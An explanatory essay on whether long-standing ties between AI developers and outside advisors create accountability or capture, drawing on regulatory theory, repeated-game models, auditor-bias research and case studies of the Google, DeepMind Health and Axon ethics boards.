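# Whether long-standing relationships between AI developers and outside advisors build accountability or capture

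## What are outside advisors, and what would count as accountability or capture?

AI developers, the companies that build systems such as chatbots, regularly consult outside advisors. These are people or bodies that advise, review or test a developer over time without being on its staff. Some sit on advisory councils, while others test models, rule on disputed decisions or hold the right to appoint company directors. Regular contact with them might oblige a company to answer for what it does (accountability), but it might also win the advisors over to the company's side (capture).

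In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its council on well-being about a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. The members unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI then had to decide whether it was obliged to do more than thank the council for its advice.

### Kinds of outside advisor

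It is hard to tell from an advisory body's name what it can do. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists six possible jobs for such a board, including advising the directors, overseeing model releases and protecting whistleblowers. One of its examples, Microsoft's Aether Committee, consists of the company's own staff, so it falls outside the definition above.

It is more useful to ask what power advisors hold, and who selects, pays and can dismiss them. The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual contracts vary.

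| Power | Typical body | Who selects it | Who pays it | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Advisory council | The developer | The developer, if anyone | The developer |
| Publish findings | Evaluator that tests models | The developer, by granting access | The developer, donors or a government | The developer, by ending access |
| Block a decision | Oversight board with binding rulings, such as Meta's | Meta at first, later mainly the board itself | Meta, through a separate trust | That trust's trustees |
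| Appoint directors | Trust with rights over the company's board | Sitting trustees, once the company has picked the first ones | The trust or the company | Fellow trustees; shareholders may be able to change the trust's terms |

Power and independence do not always go together. An evaluator may be free to publish and still depend on the developer for its next round of access. A council member with no formal power may have a university salary and lose little by resigning. Power can also be limited in scope. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, but Schuett and colleagues describe them as decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, which is a small part of what Meta does.

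Most ethics boards cannot force a company's directors to do anything. Schuett and colleagues conclude that a board with only the power to advise will often need a good relationship with the directors to reduce risk. That is a practical argument for long service and regular contact, but it also gives these advisors more reason than those with formal powers to stay on friendly terms with the people they are supposed to question.

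### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a paper about the European Union, the public administration scholar Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday use, in which accountability often means little more than good behaviour, and an observer can check whether it is met. Here, the developer is the actor and the outside advisor is the forum.

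Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires that the actor could face consequences. Some think reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens insists on at least the possibility of a consequence, because without it the actor is only supplying information. The consequence can be a fine, a veto or publicity that ruins a career, and someone other than the forum can impose it. Audit offices, for example, expose waste and usually leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. By the same reasoning, an evaluator with no power over a developer can still be part of an accountability relationship if regulators, customers or investors act on what it publishes.

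Companies readily offer transparency and consultation, but neither meets this standard. A company can publish a great deal without facing anyone who will question it. Bovens classes consultation separately because it gathers views before a decision, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. A company that asks a council about a product plan is consulting it. Accountability begins when the company has to return to the council, explain what it did with the advice and take questions.

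OpenAI's announcements show how easily advice can be confused with accountability. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that the council would advise while OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make", without saying to whom. A month later, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) said the members' role was to advise and ask questions. Questioning is one of the parts of accountability that Bovens requires, as is a duty to answer.

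### Capture

The study of capture grew up around government agencies. For Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, it occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They want three things from anyone who alleges it:

- an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn;
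- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Many accusations of capture fail this test. An industry can benefit from a rule by coincidence, because an official made a mistake, or because the rule serves both the public and the industry.

Capture also comes in degrees. In what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than no regulation would. Either could conceivably happen with outside advisors to AI developers. A softened evaluation may still catch faults that nobody else would have looked for. A council that finds nothing wrong and lends a company its credibility could do net harm if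 people become less vigilant as a result.

The definition needs some adjustment before it fits a private advisor, partly because it depends on a standard for the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, concedes that the public interest is hard to define and proposes inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Many AI advisors have no governing statute. The nearest substitutes are the advisor's written mandate and the developer's published safety commitments, and the developer will often have drafted both.

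The other difficulty is that Carpenter and Moss require intent. They do so because they think people diagnose capture far too readily, and they accept that they may miss some real cases as a result. But outsiders can rarely see what a private company intended, and an advisor who drifts without anyone planning it gives equally poor advice. For outside advisors, it makes more sense to define capture as a steady shift in a monitor's judgement or conduct towards the interests of the body it monitors, whether or not anyone intended it. This looser definition makes false accusations easier, so a finding of capture has to rest more on evidence that a shift occurred and of what caused it.

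### Co-optation and cultural capture

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the American sociologist Philip Selznick gave co-optation its classic meaning, in which an organisation under threat takes outsiders into its leadership or policy-making structure to reduce the danger they pose. Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency founded in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor farming region. The agency promised to work through local institutions, and handed much of its agricultural programme to the state agricultural colleges and their allies among the established farm organisations. These groups gave the agency political support in return for a say in its policy, and the agency compromised on public ownership of land around its reservoirs.

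So co-optation, unlike capture, can change the organisation that does the co-opting. A developer that appoints its critics to a council may quieten them, or they may change its plans. Selznick also saw that organisations can share the appearance of authority while keeping the actual power, which is the usual complaint about corporate advisory boards.

Later work suggests that the outsiders with most at stake may not gain the most. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* analysed five years of performance data from 500 organisations and argued that partners in public-sector networks can bias an organisation's actions towards its more advantaged clients. Such partners often have resources that the organisation needs, whereas members of an AI council may have much less to bargain with.

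In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak describes "cultural capture", which can happen without payment or threats. Kwak asks why American bank regulators so often favoured the banks in the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and doubts that self-interest fully explains it. Regulators are more likely to adopt a position, Kwak argues, when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social circle.

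Kwak tells an anecdote from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. A company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's existing regulator.

Laboratory research supports the psychology behind cultural capture. Kwak cites experiments in which people gave more money to members of their own arbitrarily assigned group. In another experiment, players made higher offers to the "stars" of a trivia quiz, a title given out in effect at random. These results show that slight cues affect how people treat one another, but they don't measure what happens over several years to a professional with a mandate and a reputation to protect. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided a policy.

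Identity can also help a monitor resist capture. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who already hold strong views about protecting the environment. Who is recruited may therefore matter as much as how much contact they have with the industry. A child psychiatrist who advises an AI company one day a month and sees patients on the other days also belongs to a professional group outside the company.

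### Agreement, persuasion and being ignored

An advisor who sides with a developer may simply agree with it. When the agreement is honest, the advisor usually held the same view before the relationship began and applies it to other companies too. The relationship has not changed the advisor's judgment, but the developer may still have chosen the advisor because of that view. A council of people who already agreed with the developer gives the public little protection, even if they are sincere. Shorter terms for advisors would not fix this, because the problem is in how they were selected.

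Persuasion is harder to distinguish from capture, because in both cases the advisor's opinion moves towards the company's. An advisor has been persuaded rather than captured if the same evidence would also have convinced a competent expert with no ties to the company. An advisor who changed position because of new test results can cite them and say what result would change their mind back. But developers often show advisors confidential material, so outsiders cannot always tell whether the evidence justified the change or the advisor just found it convenient to agree.

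Later events don't settle the matter either. As Kwak points out, a bad outcome doesn't prove that the policy was bad, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly. When bank regulators made many of the decisions that critics later condemned, people could plausibly disagree about what was in the public interest. The same kind of disagreement is possible over much of AI policy.

If an advisor's judgement stays independent but the developer ignores it, accountability has failed without capture. OpenAI picked the members of its well-being council, yet they unanimously opposed adult mode, so their judgement had stayed independent on at least that question. A company can still benefit from a council it ignores if the public hears about the appointments but not the advice.

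### Where an obligation comes from, and how it would show

A developer can be obligated to an advisor by law, contract, public reputation or personal relationship. Legal obligations are the firmest. A statute can compel a company to admit an inspector and answer questions even if the company no longer likes the inspector. Contractual obligations are the next firmest. Schuett and colleagues note that when an ethics board is a separate legal entity, a contract governs its relationship with the company. The contract might guarantee access to models, a written reply to each recommendation or the right to publish. But the developer negotiates the terms and can let the contract lapse.

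Reputation can hold a company to account only when people are watching. A company that has publicly announced a council risks embarrassment if members resign in protest or publish their objections, but not if a confidentiality clause keeps them quiet or nobody is paying attention. Personal relationships can work without an audience, because an executive who will face the same people next month may find it awkward to brush them off. Bovens counts informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, as accountability, so neither reputation nor personal ties need a legal document to qualify. But an advisor may also hesitate to embarrass an executive who has become a friend, and formal models of repeated dealings allow for either result.

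If a developer makes a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made, that is evidence that the relationship has created an obligation. It might postpone a profitable launch, release a report that makes it look bad, or give testers access it had wanted to refuse. Easy gestures and following advice it already agreed with are weak evidence, because a developer with no sense of obligation would do both.

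It is hard to show what a developer "would not otherwise have done." Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI had delayed the feature several times by March 2026. The company said the latest delay was because other work had a higher priority, and The Decoder also mentions an error-prone system for detecting users' ages. With that many possible causes, the delays alone cannot show that the council's advice had any effect. The test can also miss real influence. Bovens observes that accountability also works by anticipation, and a developer that drops an idea because it expects the council to condemn it may leave no trace outside the company.

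### Why the evidence has to come from older fields

People have long suspected that monitors become more lenient over time. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the young federal agency that regulated the railways. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars and politicians have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer, who may have had a stake in the matter, predicted.

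Most relationships between AI developers and outside advisors are too young to test such a prediction. OpenAI introduced the members of its council in October 2025. Meta's Oversight Board, one of the older bodies of its kind, took its first cases in 2020. Patient groups, clinical and engineering safety boards, company directors, auditors and inspectors have much longer records, so researchers can compare how the same kind of monitor behaves early and late in a relationship. None of these fields matches AI exactly. For example, the law requires listed companies to have an auditor, so a company that dismisses one must hire another. An AI developer can often drop an evaluator without replacing it, so evidence from auditing may understate the pressure on evaluators to please developers.

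## Why can repeated dealings produce either result?

A company that expects to face the same inspector next year has a reason to be honest this year, but the inspector, who also expects to be back, has a reason not to make trouble. Economists and legal scholars have studied both incentives with repeated games, which are models of how people behave when they will meet again and remember what happened before.

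### The same conditions favour cooperation and collusion

Ayres and Braithwaite argued in *Tripartism* (1991) that whatever helps a regulator and a firm learn to cooperate also helps them collude. They developed the argument in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), starting from the political scientist John Scholz's pollution example. A factory can honour the purpose of a clean-air rule or evade it, and the regulator can be flexible or insist on every detail. The table shows how much sulphur the factory removes each year and what it pays in compliance costs and penalties.

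| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator insists on every detail |
|---|---|---|
| Factory honours the rule's purpose | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Factory evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the factory and the regulator meet only once, the factory saves $1 million by evading and the regulator gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. So they end up with 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although they could have had 100 tons for $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each pursue their own advantage both end up worse off.

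Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation if both sides care enough about the future and think they will probably meet again. Suppose each side begins by cooperating and then copies what the other did last time, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. A factory that cheats this year will then face a strict regulator next year.

Braithwaite had already studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies with Peter Grabosky. Agencies that oversaw few companies or a single industry were more likely to cooperate with companies and less likely to prosecute them. The same was true of agencies whose inspectors kept visiting the same companies or often came from the industry. One would expect these conditions to encourage both cooperation and capture, so a low number of prosecutions cannot show which of the two has happened.

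Long contact also lets people gradually learn whether the other side can be corrupted and will keep a corrupt bargain. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that police corruption is more common in squads that deal with gambling and prostitution, where officers meet the same offenders repeatedly, than in burglary squads.

The usual safeguards against corruption have drawbacks. Rotating inspectors breaks up corrupt relationships, but it also removes the repeated meetings that make honesty worthwhile. Strict rules leave inspectors with fewer favours to sell, but also stop them from accepting a cheaper and better way to cut pollution.

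### Some sympathy can help

Ayres and Braithwaite treat capture as the weight a regulator gives to a firm's costs. A regulator that gives them no weight may require a factory to install an expensive scrubber even if it has already cleaned up by other means. A factory that expects this has little reason to clean up on its own. A regulator that gave some weight to the factory's costs would not require the scrubber, and both the factory and the public could be better off. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture". Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, since their definition requires a shift away from the public interest.

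A regulator who sympathizes too much with a factory becomes unwilling to punish it for cheating. This can end cooperation that was working, or replace mutual hostility with leniency that benefits only the factory.

Scholz's numbers show how hard it can be to get the balance right. Suppose that removing 25 tons of sulphur is worth $1 million to the public. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's formula, the regulator stops wanting to make excessive demands once it gives the factory's costs a third of the weight in its decisions. But at the same point it also stops wanting to punish evasion, and the factory would rather evade at a cost of $1 million than cooperate at a cost of $2 million. With other numbers, the two thresholds would differ. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that professional norms can also separate them, if regulators disapprove both of colleagues who bully honest firms and of colleagues who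 let cheats off.

### Adding a third party

Their main remedy, which they call tripartism, is to bring in a public interest group that can see all the information the regulator sees, take part when the regulator and the firm make deals, and take the firm to court if the regulator will not.

Workplace safety is their simplest example. A union's safety representative would accompany the inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit and receive the report. If the inspector failed to act on a dangerous machine, the representative could bring a case. By 1992, most Australian states had moved in this direction.

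A firm could try to capture the union as well as the regulator, but capturing both costs more. If several groups have these powers, the firm has to win over all of them, because any one can go to court. Some activists cannot be bought. A group that gives in also risks losing its place to a rival if outsiders can see its deals.

The danger is that such groups will attack firms that are behaving well. In a study of 34 US states, Scholz found that worker safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and that poor enforcement may cause complaints. They add that a group with no inside information does best to attack both honest firms and cheats, because it cannot tell them apart. On this view, more access should make the group more reasonable. That is plausible, but they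 describe their case for tripartism as "purely theoretical".

Outsiders who read an evaluator's published report learn only what the evaluator chose, or was free, to include. They were not present for the evaluator's discussions with the developer, and they usually cannot make the developer do anything.

### Collusion between supervisor and supervised

The economist Jean Tirole raised a similar worry in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper on a model published the following year. The model has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the supervisor checks a sample and reports to the owner. If the owner can see every payment, the owner can easily get the truth by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, which gives the supervisor no reason to lie.

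If the worker and the supervisor can exchange favours that the owner cannot see, they can agree to report fewer faults and share the benefit. In Tirole's most extreme case, the supervisor's reports become worthless and the owner would do better without a supervisor.

These favours are rarely cash, because cash leaves evidence. Workers can avoid making trouble for a foreman who protects them. Defence contractors can hire officials who once oversaw them and say they hired them for their talent. Tirole also counts mutual affection and respect as favours. No court will enforce such bargains, so they depend largely on the two sides continuing to deal with each other, and they are easier to keep the longer the relationship lasts.

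A supervisor may also have a long relationship with the owner, which discourages favoring the worker. For example, a professor who praises every student will eventually lose the trust of other universities. But Tirole expects this influence to be weaker in many cases, because the worker knows at once whether the supervisor has kept the bargain, while the owner may need years to notice. Similarly, a developer knows what an evaluator found in its model, but the public may never find out.

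Many AI evaluators are in a worse position than Tirole's supervisor in one respect. In the model, the owner hires the supervisor, so the worker has to offer favours in secret. A developer that selects its own evaluator can openly offer access, fees and renewal.

A supervisor can also collude without filing a false report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who agrees in advance to stop monitoring. An evaluator could similarly agree to run only narrow tests and still write a report that is entirely true.

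Tirole's remedies include independent auditors, consulting firms and civil servants who move between posts, all of whom have less to gain from a long friendship. But Tirole concedes that consultants are expensive and often see less of what is going on.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer and an evaluator deal with each other once a year. Each multiplies next year's gains and losses by *d*, a number between 0 and 1, to compare them with this year's. As in Scholz's work, *d* combines patience with the chance that the relationship will continue. If patience alone would give next year a weight of 0.95, and there is a 79% chance of another round, *d* is 0.95 × 0.79, or about 0.75.

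If the developer hides a problem from the evaluator, it gains *g* once but loses credibility worth *v* in every later year. With a yearly discount factor of *d*, those losses are worth *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv*/(1 − *d*) today. The developer therefore discloses the problem if *g* is no greater than *dv*/(1 − *d*).

If the evaluator publishes a damaging finding, it gains *b* once, perhaps in reputation, but loses renewals worth *r* in every later year. It stays silent if *b* is no greater than *dr*/(1 − *d*).

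Let *g* and *b* both equal 6, and let *v* equal 2. The table shows the future losses each side must weigh against its immediate gain of 6.

| Weight on next year (*d*) | Developer's loss if it hides a problem | Evaluator's loss if it publishes, with *r* = 2 | Evaluator's loss if it publishes, with *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 38 | 9.5 |

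When *r* is 2, openness and silence both become worthwhile once *d* reaches 0.75, so the developer shows the evaluator everything and the evaluator tells nobody. The public learns nothing, though both sides may sincerely say they trust each other greatly.

Shortening the relationship lowers *d* for both sides. If *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the evaluator is willing to publish, but the developer now hides its problems. Letting someone other than the developer decide on renewal works better, because it lowers *r* without changing *v*. Suppose a regulator or an independent fund decides who gets the next contract, and *r* falls to 0.5. At *d* = 0.8, the developer still stays open, since hiding problems would gain it 6 but lose it 8. The evaluator now publishes, since publishing would gain it 6 and lose it only 2. The evaluator would have reason to stay silent again only if *d* rose to about 0.92.

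A third party can have a similar effect. If other researchers might expose the evaluator's silence, the evaluator must add the expected damage to the gain it gives up by not publishing. With *r* still at 2 and *d* at 0.8, publishing is the better choice whenever the expected damage exceeds 2.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the evaluator always discovers what the developer hid. If the chance of discovery were only 50%, the expected loss at *d* = 0.8 would fall from 8 to 4, and the developer would hide the problem. The thresholds also show only which patterns of behavior can last, not which will occur. *Tripartism* notes that when steady cooperation is possible in a repeated game, infinitely many less rewarding patterns are possible too.

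Real people also don't always weigh gains against losses. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that some campaigners and officials will do what they think is right whatever the consequences, while many regulators avoid conflict just because it is unpleasant. People within a company may also disagree, as when engineers want to disclose a fault that executives would rather hide.

The model's most important omission may be that it keeps *g* fixed when *r* changes. A developer has more to gain from hiding a problem if it expects the evaluator to publish. At *d* = 0.8, the developer stops being open once *g* rises above 8. Making the evaluator more independent could therefore leave it with less to report.

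### What people tell a friendly monitor

Company boards face this difficulty because directors both advise the chief executive and monitor them. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, modelled the chief executive's choice about what to tell the board. Disclosure brings better advice but also helps the board monitor more closely, so a chief executive may share more with a friendly board than with a tough, independent one. Even without any bargain or exchange of favours, a friendly board can therefore monitor the chief executive less and still leave shareholders better off.

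This is a serious argument for closeness. A hostile investigator with legal powers can demand documents, but has to know which ones to ask for. An engineer who trusts an evaluator might mention a worrying result that nobody wrote up, or explain why an impressive test score is misleading. Early warnings are especially useful because the developer can still change its plans. In Scholz's example, the cooperative pair also removed more sulphur than the hostile pair, at lower cost.

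CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a later model in which chief executives who start out knowing much more than their directors tend to have friendly boards. AI developers likewise know far more about their unreleased models than any outsider does. In the model, shareholders who want the chief executive to talk to the board often combine a friendly board with a generous grant of shares, which gives the chief executive less reason to expand the company for its own sake. Earlier researchers had often taken friendly boards and generous pay as a sign that managers were serving their own interests. Because the pattern fits both explanations, friendliness alone is weak evidence of capture.

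But the argument applies only partly to AI. In these models, the board is friendly because that serves the shareholders, who also bear the losses if monitoring is too weak. When a developer picks a friendly advisor, much of the harm from weak monitoring may fall on the public, which had no say in the choice. And what the advisor learns in confidence helps the public only if the advisor can change the developer's mind or tell someone else who can.

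One response is to give advice and monitoring to separate bodies, as some countries do with company boards. Adams and Ferreira use their model to compare single boards with such dual systems. A developer might have a trusted council that hears about problems early and a separate evaluator with the right to publish. This would work only if the developer believed the council would not pass on what it heard to the evaluator, who would then miss some of the most useful information. We cannot learn from models how large that loss is, or whether real directors become less demanding as they serve longer.

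### Bias without a bargain

An evaluator can also come to favour a developer without noticing. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that this happened to American auditors, whose clients hired them, paid them and could dismiss them. According to the paper, deliberate corruption is the exception, and most auditors sincerely believe they are objective while a series of small pressures biases their judgement. The paper calls this process "moral seduction".

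People with a stake in a conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it and look harder for faults in the evidence against it. They are also more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. That matters in auditing, because the client prepares the accounts and the auditor decides whether to accept them. An outside reviewer who comments on a developer's safety report is in much the same position.

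Moore and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how the problem could grow. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that is barely permissible. The next year, the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor lets it pass, partly to justify the earlier decision. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they have done. A new auditor would have no earlier decisions to defend, so Moore and colleagues suggest requiring companies to change audit firms on a fixed schedule.

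*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports later experiments in which affiliation with an interested party swayed people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. This suggests that they believed their own biased assessments. In the worked example, lowering *r* would remove the evaluator's financial reason for silence, but the evaluator might still fail to see the finding as damaging.

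Accountability can make this bias worse if the monitor answers to the wrong people. Moore and colleagues draw on research showing that people who must justify themselves to a powerful audience with known opinions tend to find reasons to agree with it. An auditor's client and senior partners are that kind of audience. People think more critically when they answer to experts whose respect they need but whose views they can't easily guess. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, had an internal group meant to play this role. The firm's leaders overruled the group's advice on Enron, which later collapsed in an accounting scandal.

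Unconscious bias is hard to prove because it leaves no incriminating documents. When US securities regulators held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, the industry's lobbyists said nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues compare this argument to demanding proof that smoking caused a particular person's lung cancer. The comparison is fair, but it also means that a biased auditor's record can look the same as an unbiased auditor's. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare many monitors who have close ties to their clients with others who do not.

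In 2006 that evidence was incomplete. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether consulting fees had biased audits, and that the evidence on hiring and firing was indirect. Nelson, a critic, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before changing the system. *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006) replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Researchers have since run more direct tests than either side had then, in experiments that changed who paid auditors and how often inspectors rotated.

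## What did the dissolved AI ethics boards achieve, and why did they end?

Between 2016 and 2022, Google, its sister company DeepMind, the police equipment maker Axon and the social network Twitter each set up a panel of outsiders to advise on ethics or safety. None of the four still exists. Axon and Twitter did not build chatbots, but they worked with their advisors on much the same terms as AI developers do.

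| | Google's council | DeepMind Health's reviewers | Axon's board | Twitter's council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2019 (never met) | 2016–2018 | 2018–2022 | 2016–2022 |
| Mandate | Advise on the ethics of AI | Examine the unit's work and report publicly | Advise on AI products for police | Advise on safety rules and tools |
| Who chose members | Google | DeepMind | Axon at first, later largely the board | Twitter |
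| Pay | None | None at first | Up to $15,000 a year, plus travel | None |
| Access | None before it closed | Staff and systems | Unreleased products, in confidence | Whatever Twitter chose to share |
| End | Google closed it after staff protests | DeepMind closed it when the unit moved to Google | Nine of twelve members resigned | Twitter dissolved it after a change of owner |

### Google chose advisors its staff would not accept

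Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in late March 2019. Its eight members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,400 employees signed a petition to remove James over past comments that they called anti-trans and anti-immigrant, according to the Press Herald. Another member, the Carnegie Mellon professor Alessandro Acquisti, had already turned down the invitation. Google then scrapped the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

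The plan had other weaknesses. Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, point out that Google expected the members to work unpaid and meet four times a year. It was also unclear which projects they would look at, or which executive would act on their advice. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University complained that Google had never explained how it picked the members. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, criticised Google for not telling the members whom they would be working with.

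The council's defenders included Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve on it. She thought its political diversity made sense and did not believe Google wanted the council just for show. She thought the company wanted it partly because it worried about liability and needed evidence that it had tried to build its products properly.

Google's council never met, so it offers no evidence of how years of contact affect advisors or a company. Its collapse shows that executives cannot make a panel legitimate just by appointing it. Google gave way to its employees, who had also pushed it to drop a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video. Google needed their work, which gave them leverage the council lacked.

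### DeepMind's reviewers lost their subject

In July 2016, DeepMind appointed nine public figures as Independent Reviewers of DeepMind Health, which worked with British hospitals. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel, which included Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*. Journalists and academics were already criticizing DeepMind's deal with the Royal Free hospital trust in London, which had given the company the records of about 1.6 million patients to build Streams. This app, DeepMind Health's main product, warned clinicians when a patient's kidneys might be failing.

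DeepMind let the reviewers question its staff and publish their findings, and gave them a budget to commission their own investigations. The reviewers hired a security firm to test the unit's systems. Their first annual report came out in July 2017, days after the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law in sharing the records. The reviewers criticised DeepMind for not involving patients and the public early enough. In their second report, in June 2018, they asked how the unit meant to make money, how it would avoid gaining monopoly power, and how independent it was of Alphabet, the parent company of DeepMind and Google.

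DeepMind paid for this panel and chose its members, but the reviewers still wrote two critical reports. Their effect on the company is harder to establish. DeepMind replaced its first agreement with the Royal Free, published its contracts and began to consult patients, but the press and the regulator were also pressing for changes like these.

In November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. DeepMind said it had set up the panel for a British unit and that the arrangement would probably not suit a global one. The legal scholar Julia Powles, a long-standing critic of the Royal Free deal, accused DeepMind of breaking its promise never to connect patients' data to Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data.

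Google needed the hospitals' agreement to take over the work because they had contracts. The review panel had no contract that bound Google, so although it had been right to ask about Alphabet, nobody had to explain the takeover to it. Any obligation DeepMind felt to the panel ended when the health unit stopped being a separate business.

### Axon's board had close ties and good access

Axon makes Tasers, which are electric shock weapons, and is the largest US supplier of police body cameras. Its AI ethics board lasted four years and left detailed records, so it is the best test among these cases of whether repeated dealings lead to accountability or capture. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board's job was to advise and "not to formally approve particular products". Axon promised to discuss any product that raised ethical concerns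 with the board before launching it, but did not promise to follow the board's advice.

Axon picked the board's first members. It invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates, but most refused. In April 2018, about 40 civil rights groups wrote to the new board, arguing that no safeguard could make live face recognition on body cameras acceptable. Some advocates also objected to the non-disclosure agreements that members had to sign. The members replied that the agreements let Axon's engineers speak freely, and that members could discuss any product once Axon had made it public. But if Axon dropped a product before then, members could not disclose what they knew about it.

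Members of Axon's ethics board could receive $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Some took the money, while others refused it or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 towards the costs of the Policing Project, a centre at New York University that staffed the board and drafted its reports. The centre's director, the law professor Barry Friedman, sat on the board. Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended the meetings.

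The board was highly exposed to capture because Axon chose its members, paid them fees, held them to confidentiality and gave them regular contact with its boss. But the members also got what they needed to do the job. They wrote in 2019 that Axon had never refused them information. Early on, they complained that Axon's presentations left them little time in meetings to talk among themselves, and Axon responded by sending short videos in advance. One member also served as a contact for Axon employees with ethical concerns.

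### The 2019 promise on face recognition was cheap

Axon's board spent much of its first year on face recognition, and concluded in June 2019 that the technology was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras. The technology made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. The members said Axon should at least wait until it was far more accurate and worked equally well for every group. They also wanted real evidence of benefits, and an open democratic process before any police force adopted it.

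They asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching, the kind of face recognition that identifies people by comparing their faces with a database. Smith agreed not to sell it on body cameras "at this time", in a statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. Friedman applauded the decision in Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*.

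Axon probably gave up little by making the promise. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, and camera batteries could not power continuous scanning through an officer's shift. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, says that it too has chosen not to use face recognition on body cameras to proactively identify people, and civil liberties campaigners were pressing the whole industry. Axon might well have held off without a board, though perhaps less publicly.

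Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) provides somewhat better evidence of influence. The signatories credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a new tool for collecting social media data, support laws on licence plate readers and set up a coalition of community advisors. Giving up an existing product is a more convincing sacrifice than promising not to build one. The members had some reason to overstate their achievements, since they had given years to the work, but they were unlikely to be flattering Axon in a statement that also denounced it.

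They also valued membership because it gave them an early view of a major police supplier's plans, which they could use to inform legislators and the public. For example, after Axon said it would enter the market for licence plate readers, the board published a report calling for regulation of the whole industry.

### The Taser drone

In 2021, Axon told its AI ethics board that it planned a Taser that could be mounted on drones and robots. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of work on the proposal. The board considered only the use it found most persuasive, in which police face an armed person and might otherwise shoot. It then designed the safest trial it could. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before an officer could fire it, the public could see video of each use, and police would need approval from a legislature.

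Despite these safeguards, the board voted eight to four against a trial. The four in favour pointed out that US police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the past year, and thought a trial in a few cities was worth the risk. The majority doubted that the safeguards would work outside the trial. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, many enforce their own rules badly, and officers fired by one often find work at another.

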